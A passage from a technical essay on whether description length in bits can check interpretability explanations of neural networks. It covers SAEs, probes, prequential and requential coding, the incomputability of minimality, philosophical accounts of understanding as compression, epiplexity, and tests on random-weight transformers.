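At layer 0, the probe predicted arbitrary labels more accurately than real ones, but the arbitrary labels took more bits to encode because the probe had to memorise them. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than 6 percentage points, while the arbitrary labels took more than five times as many bits. Prequential coding, which avoids sending the probe's weights, gave similar results. Counting bits therefore distinguished a genuine relation to human concepts from memorisation much better than accuracy did. But the bit count reflects how hard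 the relation is for a probe to learn, and a person might find it easier or harder.

The other measurement concerns algorithms instead of labels. Researchers often claim that a network follows some algorithm, and support the claim with a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by replacing a variable's value with its value on another input and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can pass this test on any network that solves the task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. An explanation that doesn't count the bits in its map can therefore pass the test without giving any information about how the network works.

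Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used the same kind of test as Deshpande, in which a model works out which of two named people receives something, and an algorithm that decides by checking the order of the names. With a complicated map, the algorithm passed the test perfectly on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training, and a linear map came close to perfect only at the end.

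So training reduced the complexity of the map needed to find a human-designed algorithm in the network. This gives some support to the idea that networks that perform well become easier to relate to human concepts. But Sutter and colleagues measured complexity by the type and size of the map rather than in bits, and this experiment tested only one algorithm. The method also can't detect an alien concept, because someone has to think of an algorithm before testing for it.

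## What it costs to check a compression claim

A plain count of bits is easier to check than a score with a human-dependent term, but how much anyone can check depends on what the number is supposed to mean. When researchers report that an SAE describes GPT-2's activations in 1,405 bits per token, they could be making any of these claims:

- *Existence*: there is a description of this length.
- *Accuracy*: the activations rebuilt from it are within the tolerance.
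- *Minimality*: no shorter description is within the tolerance.

A phrase like "the description length of this network" combines the claims that a description of that length exists, that it is accurate, and that no shorter one would do. A checker can settle existence, and accuracy on any given data, by decoding the description and measuring the result, but no general method can settle whether the description is the shortest.

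### Decoding and measuring

The checker needs the message, the decoder and the original activations, but doesn't need to know how the author found the description or whether the author is honest. If the message decodes to the original activations within the tolerance, this proves that a description of that length exists.

Researchers rarely encode an actual message. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate an entropy, and Fel and colleagues mostly estimate lengths from variances. Neither figure includes the bits needed to send the receiver the underlying probabilities. An SAE with 25,000 features and 7-bit strengths has 128 possible values per feature, so sending a 10-bit frequency for each value would take 32 million bits. That adds about 0.3 bits per token over 100 million tokens, but 32 bits per token over one million.

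Measuring the error takes fairly little computation. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate that running a language model takes two operations per parameter for each token. To test an SAE on 3,000 texts of 128 tokens, a checker would run GPT-2 twice on each text, once with the real activations and once with the SAE's reconstructions of them. This takes about 190 trillion operations, not much more than the brute-force proof for the tiny network that finds the largest of four numbers. But there are about 10⁶⁰² possible texts of 128 tokens, so the checker can only test a sample.

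### What a random sample guarantees

Call an input a failure if the error on it exceeds the tolerance, and suppose that an explanation fails on a fraction p of all inputs. The chance that n random inputs include no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random inputs is just under 5%. A checker who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With no failures in n inputs, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million inputs. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and three would raise it to about 0.26%.

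This guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the sample. A sample of English web pages gives no guarantee for Korean medical records or for prompts designed to cause trouble. Even within the distribution, a failure that depends on a phrase found in one text in ten million will almost certainly be missing from the sample. A system that handles a billion requests a day could also fail on a million of them and stay within the bound.

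The inputs must also be independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so 3,000 tokens from 20 texts provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent draws. The author also has to commit to the explanation before the checker draws the sample. If an author submits 100 explanations that each fail on 0.1% of inputs, about five will pass by luck. Keeping the same confidence across all 100 requires testing each one on about 7,600 inputs.

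Many tolerances limit the average error instead of the number of failures, and averages are harder to check. Suppose the error is 10,000 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the others. The true average is 1, but a sample of 3,000 inputs will include none of the bad ones 74% of the time and give an average of zero. The checker can rule this out only by knowing how large a single error can get.

### Why nobody can check minimality in general

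The length of the shortest description of a string in a general-purpose programming language is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and there is a short proof that no program can calculate it for every string.

Suppose such a program existed and was 50,000 bits long. We could use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. (One must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits.) The second program contains the original program, the number one million and a few lines of instructions, so it is perhaps 51,000 bits long. It would therefore print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist. The argument is a version of Berry's paradox, in which the eleven-word phrase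 "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words" seems to define that very number.

Trying all the short programs doesn't get around this, because some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs every program up to about the length of the data for a limited time, records the shortest one that prints the data, and then keeps extending the time. The length of that program never rises and eventually reaches the true complexity, but no test can show when it has done so or guarantee how close it is. Researchers have also found fast ways to compute a fairly short list of candidates that must include a nearly shortest description, but they can't tell in general which candidate it is.

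*Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) shows that there is also a limit to proving minimality in particular cases. The argument uses a set of axioms that prove only true statements, and a program that searches through all proofs from them. The program looks for a proof that some string has a complexity greater than the program's own length, and then prints that string. The search can't succeed, because the program would then print a string too complex for any program of its length to print. The program is only slightly longer than the axioms, so n bits of axioms can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above n + c, where c is a constant.

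Proving that a description is the shortest means proving that no shorter one exists, which is impossible for descriptions much longer than the axioms used in the proof. Finzi and colleagues report that on typical machines the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while frontier AI models encode terabytes. Raatikainen (1998) disputes the usual view that the limit measures how powerful the axioms are, but this doesn't remove the limit.

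Description length has a known lower bound when the data come from a known random process. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows that if someone assigns labels to images at random, there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that any program can save more than 21 bits on them. This makes random labels a useful control, but a trained network's activations don't come from a known distribution.

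If decoding time is limited, a checker could in principle confirm that a program is the shortest one that rebuilds the data by running every shorter program up to the time limit. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, which is too many to run.

### Finding the sparsest code

Another way to avoid uncomputability is to allow only one kind of description. For example, we can fix an SAE's dictionary and look for the smallest set of features that reconstructs one activation vector to within the tolerance. The number of sets to try is then finite, but there are about 10¹⁹⁵ ways to choose 65 features out of 25,000.

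In 1995 Natarajan proved that finding the sparsest code is *NP-hard*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose an activation vector consists of 300 ones, and each feature's direction has three ones and 297 zeros. Each feature reaches only three positions, so rebuilding the vector exactly takes at least 100 features, and 100 are enough only if they cover every position without overlapping. Deciding whether such a set exists is known to be NP-hard, and a method that always found the sparsest code could also decide this. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, revised Natarajan's proof and extended it to codes without negative strengths, the kind SAEs use.

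Finding the best dictionary is hard as well. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary that allows the sparsest codes is NP-hard. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even a large factor of the best sparsity. The problem becomes trivial if the dictionary can have as many entries as there are vectors, which is one more reason to count the decoder's bits.

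These results are about the hardest cases, and real activations may be easier. Fast methods provably find the sparsest exact code if it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active features, where μ is the greatest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. But with 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions, μ can't be below about 0.036, so this guarantee covers at most 14 active features. The GPT-2 SAE uses 65 on average. Its encoder picks them in a single pass without searching for alternatives, so there may well be smaller sets of features that reconstruct the activations equally well.

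A published description length is the shortest that anyone has submitted so far, so a score only compares submitted explanations. That is enough to choose between two SAEs, but it can't establish claims about the network itself, such as Anthropic's suggestion that features are the simplest factorization of the activations, because nobody can confirm that a given factorization is the simplest.

### Worst-case claims

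For some explanations, a low failure rate is not enough. The parameter decompositions of Bushnaq and colleagues, for instance, must still work when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed, and the adversarial search used to test this only approximates checking every combination.

If the search finds a harmful combination, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once with those pieces removed. If it finds none, a longer search may still find one, as happened with this method. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem. If a 20-step search found no failure on any of 3,000 random texts, the checker could conclude that a 20-step search would find failures on fewer than about 0.1% of texts, but a 320-step search might find them on most texts.

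A proof gives an upper bound on the worst error by assuming the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The largest error found by a search gives a lower bound, so a checker with both figures knows the range the worst error lies in. But if the range is wide, the checker can't tell whether the search was too weak or the proof's bound too loose.

### What to fix before comparing scores

Two scores are comparable only if their authors made the same choices on several points, preferably before they saw the results:

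| What to fix | How it can change the comparison |
|---|---|
| Code | Naming the active features of the GPT-2 SAE takes 950 bits with one code and 652 with another. |
| Numerical precision | Sending each strength with 16 bits instead of 7 adds 585 bits per token. |
| Tolerance | A limit on the average error allows rare large errors, which a limit on every input would exclude. |
| Data | An SAE that describes English prose briefly may need many more bits for computer code. |
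| Decoder cost | The GPT-2 SAE's decoder adds 134 bits per token over 1 million tokens, and about 1 over 100 million. |
| Decoding time | A very short program may take too long to run for anyone to use or check it. |

Precision also affects proofs. Computers round the numbers they store, so a theorem about exact arithmetic doesn't automatically apply to the network someone runs. Gross and colleagues needed an additional argument to cover the difference. Finzi and colleagues limit decoding time in their definition of description length by considering only programs that finish within a set number of steps.

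### Charging for a learned decoder

The cost of the decoder is the hardest of these to settle. Leaving it out rewards memorisation, but writing out every weight in full makes almost any network look absurdly long. Blier and Ollivier compared several ways of sending the labels of two image collections to a receiver who already has the images. The lengths are in kilobits:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
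|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 166 |
| Network weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed network weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The two middle rows don't even include the labels, whereas prequential coding gives the receiver both the labels and a trained network in far fewer bits than the labels alone would take.

Prequential coding never sends the weights, because the sender and receiver train the same network on each batch of labels as it arrives. Suppose there are 4,000 labels with ten possible values, in four batches of 1,000. The first batch takes about 3,300 bits because the network is untrained. As its predictions improve, the others take 1,500, 800 and 600, for a total of 6,200. If the finished network could encode all 4,000 labels in 2,000 bits, the remaining 4,200 count as the network's description length.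 On a graph of bits per label during training, this length is the area between the curve and its final level. A network that learns its task from a few examples therefore has a short description, however many weights it has.

The same scheme could in principle include an SAE's decoder in the description length. The sender would transmit the first activations with a simple numerical code, and both sides would train an SAE on the activations the receiver had rebuilt. The sender would then use the SAE's features to describe the next batch, and the process would repeat. A dictionary that only memorised earlier activations wouldn't shorten the message, because its entries wouldn't help describe the next batch.

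The receiver can repeat the training only if it has the same setup as the sender. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) lists the parts of this setup as the network's architecture, training procedure, method for choosing settings, weight initialization, random seed and random number generator. Most of these take few bits to send. Identifying the best of 1,000 settings, for example, takes only 10 more bits. But a pretrained starting network can contain a great deal of information that the description length leaves out. The reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder starts as a partial copy of the network under study, so prequential coding would count only what the reconstructor learned afterwards.

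A checker using this method must also repeat the training. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), computing the exact code length would require training a new model from scratch for every additional example, so researchers work in batches. If each batch doubles the amount of data, all the training runs together take less than twice the computation of the last one. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For an SAE like the one for GPT-2, with 38 million parameters and 300 million training tokens, a single run takes about 70 quadrillion operations, more than 350 times as many as the test on 3,000 texts. The sender and receiver must also round every number in the same way, or their copies of the model will differ and the receiver won't be able to decode the message.

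Large networks can do badly early on because they overfit the first few batches. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new CIFAR-10 labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but took 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Letting the sender switch between models reduces this problem. A better training procedure can also shorten the description without changing the architecture.

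The 6,200 bits in the example are an upper limit on the shortest description of the labels and the network together, because the receiver can rebuild both from them. The 4,200 bits for the network alone are only an estimate, because they come from subtracting one upper limit from another. If the shortest description of both took 6,000 bits, and the shortest description of the labels for someone who has the network took 1,000 instead of 2,000, the network alone would need about 5,000 bits, more than the estimate.

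Finzi and colleagues avoid this with *requential coding*, in which a teacher network generates the examples that the receiver's network, the student, learns from. Any typical examples will do, so the sender needs bits only for the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's. The result is an actual code for the student, with a known decoding time. It typically takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as a prequential estimate. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods tended to rank datasets similarly.

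### The proposals side by side

The table leaves out minimality, which stays unchecked in every row.

| Proposal | What the sender encodes | What the checker runs | What the checker must trust | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total information (Anthropic, 2023) | Activations, as a sparse code and a dictionary | Multiplies the two matrices, measures the error and recounts the bits | The choice of histogram bins | Whether the network has a true number of features |
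| MDL-SAE (Ayonrinde and colleagues) | Active features and their strengths | Decodes a sample and measures the error or the change in predictions | That the receiver knows how common each strength is | The decoder's bits, and whether each feature has one meaning |
| Blocks of features (Fel and colleagues) | Active blocks, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary | Decodes a sample and measures the error | A formula for normally distributed data, unless someone encodes a real message | Whether the best block size carries over to language models |
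| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | A computation that bounds accuracy on all inputs | Runs the program on the weights | The hand-written argument, unless the checker verifies it too | Everything about the network except its accuracy on the task |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | The pieces of the weights that each token needs | Removes the other pieces, at random and by adversarial search | That the search is strong enough | Harmful removals that the search missed, and how the pieces interact |
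| Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | An activation, as English text | Runs the reconstructor and measures the error | That the words keep their ordinary meanings | Most individual statements in the text |
| Compositional description length (Gauderis and colleagues) | The network's parts, their wiring and their relation to human concepts | Counts the bits for parts and wiring, and compares each part with its explanation | That networks with shorter descriptions are easier to interpret | The human-dependent term |

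A checker needs to trust the author less if they replace something the author supplied. They can draw their own test inputs, run a longer adversarial search, or train a new reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's text, as Dingeto did. Each replacement takes more computation than rerunning the author's test, and training a new reconstructor takes far more.

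## Whether understanding is a form of compression

A description length that anyone can check is useful to interpretability researchers only if shorter descriptions tend to help people understand a network. Some thinkers go further and claim that understanding something means compressing information about it. A bit count is at best a proxy for understanding unless they are right, in which case it could in principle measure understanding directly.

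### Explanation as unification

The claim grew out of an older idea in the philosophy of science. Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science explains by reducing the number of separate facts that people have to accept without explanation. In one of his examples, physicists once had to accept several unrelated laws about a gas's pressure, how fast it diffuses and how much heat it takes to warm it. The kinetic theory derives all of them from the assumption that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics.

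Facts are hard to count, because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. In 1981 Philip Kitcher proposed counting *argument patterns* instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, one pattern is to list the forces on an object, put them into force = mass × acceleration, and solve for the object's path. On Kitcher's view, the best explanations use the fewest patterns to derive the most conclusions, as long as the patterns tightly limit what may fill the blanks. Without that condition, a single pattern would explain everything: God wants X to happen, whatever God wants happens, and therefore X happens.

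A two-part code penalises this pattern without an extra rule. The pattern takes few bits to state, but it makes no outcome more likely than any other, so the sender still has to encode every X in full. For example, the pattern would not shorten a century of weather records.

### The argument that understanding is compression

In a 2002 essay, Gregory Chaitin defended the thesis that comprehension is compression. He described a scientific theory as a program that calculates observations. On this view, a theory as long as the observations explains nothing. He traced the idea to Leibniz, who remarked in 1686 that a curve can be drawn through any set of dots scattered on a page, so a curve is interesting only if its rule is simple.

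*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) turned this idea into an account of what it means for a person to understand something. On this account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. The person holds in mind a kernel of stored information and a process for unpacking it.

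He illustrates this with a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general strategy of the proof, and works out the rest. Wilkenfeld's argument from such cases has roughly these steps:

1. Someone who really understands a subject can apply what they have in mind to new cases.
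2. How well they understand it therefore depends on how much information they can generate compared with how much they have stored.
3. Generating a lot of information from a small store is what compression amounts to.
4. Understanding is therefore a matter of compression, provided that the information is useful.

The step from 1 to 2 is the most doubtful. Wilkenfeld supports it by saying that it would be odd to rank someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory equally with someone who can produce wholly new proofs. This shows that the amount a person can generate matters, but it doesn't show that the amount they have stored matters, since both people may have stored the same amount. One could also say that the student who memorised the proof lacked a skill, without mentioning how much he had stored. Wilkenfeld has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 and denies that this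 reduces his understanding of multiplication, because he can also multiply by repeated addition.

He has a separate argument about subjects that are far too complicated to hold in one's head, such as the motion of all the molecules in a gas:

1. Consider the simplest mental state that is enough for understanding the subject.
2. Either a given person's mind can hold that state or it can't.
3. If it can, the state is simpler than the subject.
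4. If it can't, that state isn't what we mean when we say that the person understands.

So anyone who understands a complicated subject does so through something simpler. This is hard to dispute, but it is much weaker than the thesis, because it leaves open whether simplifying further would improve the understanding.

The definition has some of the same gaps as bit counts for networks. If one person generates more information than another but needs a longer description to do it, the definition doesn't settle who understands better. Wilkenfeld also doesn't make clear whether the length of the unpacking process counts. For an SAE, the equivalent question is whether to count the decoder.

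Suppose 22 data points lie near a quadratic curve. To reproduce just these points, someone could store the quadratic and 22 separate errors, or a tenth-degree polynomial that fits the points closely and has only 11 coefficients. Wilkenfeld accepts the awkward consequence that the polynomial gives a better understanding of these points taken alone. The quadratic gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world, because it predicts new points. If someone scores an explanation of a network on a fixed sample of activations, the explanation could go wrong in the same way.

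Wilkenfeld says that he relies mostly on his own intuitions about cases, so cases that point the other way count against the account.

### Short descriptions that are hard to use

In 1993 Paul Humphreys raised a case of this kind against unificationism. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where p | q means that p and q are not both true. "Not p" becomes p | p, and "p or q" becomes (p | p) | (q | q). A system built on this symbol is more unified than the usual ones, but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only memorise such a system, so for them it isn't compression. The reply is fair, but it means that whether a system counts as compression depends on what people can unpack as well as on how short the description is.

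A short description can also take too long to unpack. In 1988 Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this called *logical depth*, which Finzi and colleagues describe as the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to produce a string. A million 1s are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the shortest program for them contains the flips and copies them out. A table of the moon's positions over many centuries is deeper, because it takes a long calculation to produce it from the laws of motion and a few starting values. The laws and starting values are a shorter description than the table, but the table is more useful to a sailor who needs to know tonight's tides.

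Having the seed of a pseudorandom generator also gives no understanding of the digits, even though the generator runs quickly and its output isn't deep. On Wilkenfeld's account, someone who runs it on a computer gets little credit for understanding, because they only know which button to press and haven't done the unpacking themselves. The account implies, oddly, that someone who could run the generator in their head would understand the digits extremely well.

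### Longer accounts that explain better

Making an explanation longer can also improve it. Euclid proved that no finite list contains all the prime numbers by multiplying the primes on the list together and adding 1. None of the listed primes divides the result, so its prime factors are missing from the list. A teacher might begin by saying that the aim is to construct a number that leaves a remainder when divided by any prime on the list. The proof is complete without that sentence, but a student who knows the aim can see why Euclid added 1. They also have a better chance of adapting the proof to a harder case, such as primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, where one multiplies the product by 4 and subtracts 1.

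Wilkenfeld could answer that the extra sentence lengthens the text but reduces what the student has to remember, because the student can now reconstruct the other steps from the aim. He says something similar about gravity. Relating the attraction between objects to the distortion of space-time complicates the story, but a person retains a general picture and a way to recover the details.

This is a plausible defence, but it makes the theory less useful for scoring explanations, because the theory now depends on the length of something in a person's mind. Wilkenfeld suggests that his account could in principle let people quantify understanding, but he offers no way to measure that length. Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, also links understanding to compression, but proposes that what a person grasps has the form of a graph, so the connections between facts matter too.

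### Length relative to what the reader knows

One way to account for the reader is to measure an explanation's length relative to what they already know. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define conciseness this way, as the number of bits an explanation takes given a background theory. A logician, who already knows about induction, therefore needs a shorter explanation of a proof than a beginner does.

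Relative length accounts for differences between readers, but it doesn't measure understanding either. The student who memorised the proof needs no further bits to reproduce it, whether or not he understands it. To compute relative length, someone also has to specify the background theory, and nobody has a complete list of what a human reader knows.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a further requirement, *local decodability*: a reader can retrieve one part of an explanation without decoding all of it. They measure it by how many places in the description a reader has to look up to recover a single bit. A zip file may do badly, because recovering one word can require unpacking much of the text before it. Shorter descriptions tend to require more lookups, though the exact limit on this trade-off is unknown.

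### Epiplexity

Another reply is to limit how much computation the reader can do. Finzi and colleagues build such a limit into *epiplexity*, a measure whose name is short for epistemic complexity. They start from data X produced by some random process, and consider only programs P that can both generate such data and calculate its probability within T steps. Among these, they choose the program that minimises

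|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the data that the process might produce. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The epiplexity is the length of the chosen program, and the other term is the *time-bounded entropy*. Roughly speaking, epiplexity is the structure that an observer with T steps can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer.

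The program must assign probabilities to pseudorandom digits without being told the seed. Limiting its running time alone would not give the right answer, because the generator is short and fast. If the generator is secure, no fast program can do noticeably better than treating each digit as a coin flip. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is then nearly as large as the number of digits, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. Shannon's entropy, which ignores computing time, is only the length of the seed.

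Searching through all programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues search through neural networks. For a given computing budget, they train networks of various sizes on various amounts of data. They estimate each network's description length with prequential or requential coding, add the number of bits needed to encode the data using that network, and keep the network with the smallest total. The estimate depends on how well they tune the training.

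#### Cellular automata

Their clearest test used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. Networks had to predict what a random starting row would look like after 48 steps:

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
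| 15 | Regular and repetitive | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | High | Low |
| 54 | Irregular, with recognisable shapes that move and collide | Medium | High |

The three rules take equally few bits to state, so the length of the generating program could not have revealed this difference.

A further experiment with rule 54 is hard to reconcile with the idea that better compression means better understanding. Some networks had to predict the final row directly. Their epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget, probably because they learned more of the shapes and how these collide. Another type of network could work out the intermediate rows one at a time. Above a certain budget, this type suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. With enough computing power, the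 shortest description came from brute-force simulation, which doesn't need the concepts a person would use to make sense of the pattern.

#### Chess, text and images

Finzi and colleagues also tested whether networks learn more reusable information from data with higher epiplexity. They trained networks on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final position. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, since the network then has to work out how the game could have led there. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained with the position first solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging how far ahead a player was.

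At a fixed computing budget, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small synthetic images, where more than 99% of the information looked random. This ranking agrees with the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does. A method for selecting training text also increased both estimated epiplexity and performance on later tasks. These results suggest that training data with higher epiplexity is more useful for other tasks, but they come from only a few comparisons.

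#### Structure that is no use

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, studied an easier-to-compute approximation of epiplexity that others had designed for training networks. They proved that two representations can get the same score on this approximation even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows nothing better than guessing.

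They also trained image networks with different objectives. A separate observer could predict the representation from one objective well, which reduced the observer's error by 84%, compared with 19% for another objective. Yet the more predictable representation was only 3.3% accurate on a standard image-recognition test, while the other was 7.0% accurate. Both accuracies are low because training was short, and the results concern the approximation rather than epiplexity itself.

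Another limitation of epiplexity is that it measures how much structure there is to learn from data, while a researcher with an explanation of a network wants to know how well the explanation conveys that structure to a person. The observers in these experiments were neural networks, and applying the measure to people would require a model of what a person can work out in a given time.

### Simplicity among other virtues

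Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that good explanations compress, but they count only compressions that help people understand. This condition excludes the zip file, but it can't define understanding because it already relies on that notion. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they therefore list simplicity as one of several *explanatory virtues*, properties they take to be signs that an explanation is true. The list draws on Bayesian statistics and on philosophers of science including Thomas Kuhn, Karl Popper, David Deutsch and Carl Hempel.

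A total description length, including the bits for any remaining error, covers some of these virtues better than others:

| Virtue | Meaning | Whether a bit count reflects it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the known data | Yes |
| Simplicity | It is short, or refers to few things | Yes |
| Co-explanation | It explains observations together better than one at a time | Only if the code describes them together |
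| Being hard to vary | Changing a detail makes it worse | Partly |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that were not available to its author | Only if someone tests it on new data |
| Causal mechanism | It gives each step from cause to effect | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | Only if they shorten the description |

Co-explanation has an exact definition. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time but always land the same way. Describing them separately takes two bits and describing them together takes one, so an explanation that includes the link gets one bit of co-explanation. The usual bit count for an SAE describes each token separately, so it can't count in an explanation's favor that it connects what happens at different tokens.

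#### Explanations that are hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. With complexity measured in bits, this is the length of a two-part code with the sign reversed. An explanation that is hard to vary is therefore one whose total description no small edit can shorten.

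However, the formula misses part of the idea. They borrow an example from Deutsch, the Greek myth in which winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the story's length nor its prediction that winter comes every year. The myth could pass under the formula because this edit doesn't improve the score. A formula that ruled out the myth would have to require every edit to make the score worse. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and changing the details of that explanation would spoil its predictions, including the correct one that the hemispheres have opposite seasons.

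Explanations of networks can have interchangeable details too. For example, a natural language autoencoder can consistently swap the names of two countries without lowering its score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related criticism that some SAE features help to rebuild the activations but hardly affect the network's output. The strengths of these features can therefore vary almost freely without changing what the explanation implies about the network's behaviour.

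#### Causes and new predictions

A correlation can reduce the bit count even if neither variable causes the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of predicting with 85% confidence that ice cream sales will be above average on days with a reported shark attack. If sales are otherwise equally likely to be above or below average, this correlation reduces the bits needed to report which it was from 1 to 0.61 on those days. But shark attacks don't increase ice cream sales. Hot weather probably increases both. Testing this would require an intervention, such as the ablations researchers perform on parts of a network.

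Some philosophers don't think that understanding something requires knowing its causes. Wilkenfeld argues that knowing that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War helps a person understand the assassination, even though the war was an effect. One can infer from the war that the victim was important and that the killers were probably foreign. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do require explanations to give a causal mechanism in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers want to know how a network produces its output.

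Fruitfulness matters for a similar reason. People want explanations that still work on new inputs. Short descriptions of data often generalise well, as in the prequential measurements of Yang and colleagues, but counting the bits needed to describe old data doesn't test whether a description will generalise.

#### Weighing the virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They illustrate the need for simplicity with a record of every calculation that a network performs on an input. The record is accurate, causal and testable, but too complex to be a good explanation. Conspiracy theories fail in a different way, because they connect many facts but need more and more complicated additions to deal with evidence against them.

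Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rated four approaches to interpretability on each virtue: grouping similar inputs or activations into clusters, SAEs, circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour) and compact proofs. Circuits and compact proofs did well on causal mechanism, SAEs moderately and clustering poorly. Only compact proofs got even a moderate rating on lawfulness. The ratings are their own judgements, made with a rubric they wrote, and they did not test whether explanations with more of these virtues are more often correct. They also give no exact weights for the virtues, so a researcher still has to decide which matters more for the task when a shorter explanation is less accurate or harder to apply to new cases.

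## Tests of whether compression finds what researchers want

Ayonrinde and Jaburi based their ratings on their own judgement. An experiment can instead compare a compression score with an independent standard, such as whether the network has had any training, or whether a feature responds in every case its label covers. The main experiments of this kind on networks use L0, the average number of active features, as a stand-in for description length, usually along with reconstruction error. None of them counts all the bits a receiver would need.

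### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned concepts. If a score is just as good for such a network as for a trained one, it must be measuring something else. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random copies of each model. One was the model before training. For another, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the average and spread of the weights in each matrix. They then trained SAEs with 32 active features per token on the original models and the copies.

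To score the features, a language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the label to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a set of passages. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and the reconstruction measures were broadly similar. In the smallest models, the trained network had a larger advantage. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise as input to the trained network, so that no word had a consistent representation.

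Counting bits might not have distinguished the trained network from the random ones. The SAEs for the largest model have 262,144 features, so it takes 18 bits to identify each active feature. With 32 active features per token and 7 bits for each one's strength, the simple bound is 32 × (7 + 18) = 800 bits per token for both the trained network and the random ones. The entropy method could give different totals.

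One possible reason for the similarity is that the text itself has a short description in terms of a few items, and random layers preserve it. Suppose that the vector entering a layer is x = Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a short list of active features. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The receiver needs a new dictionary, WD, but the list z is unchanged, so it takes the same number of bits. Random layers may also create sparsity. In a toy experiment, a small random network turned structureless noise into outputs that an SAE could describe almost as sparsely as its outputs from structured data. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect matters more in language models.

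On either account, the SAE can still describe the random network correctly. The network's activations do depend on which word is present, and a feature for "papers" captures that. But the description is short because of the text or the architecture, so it doesn't show anything the network learned.

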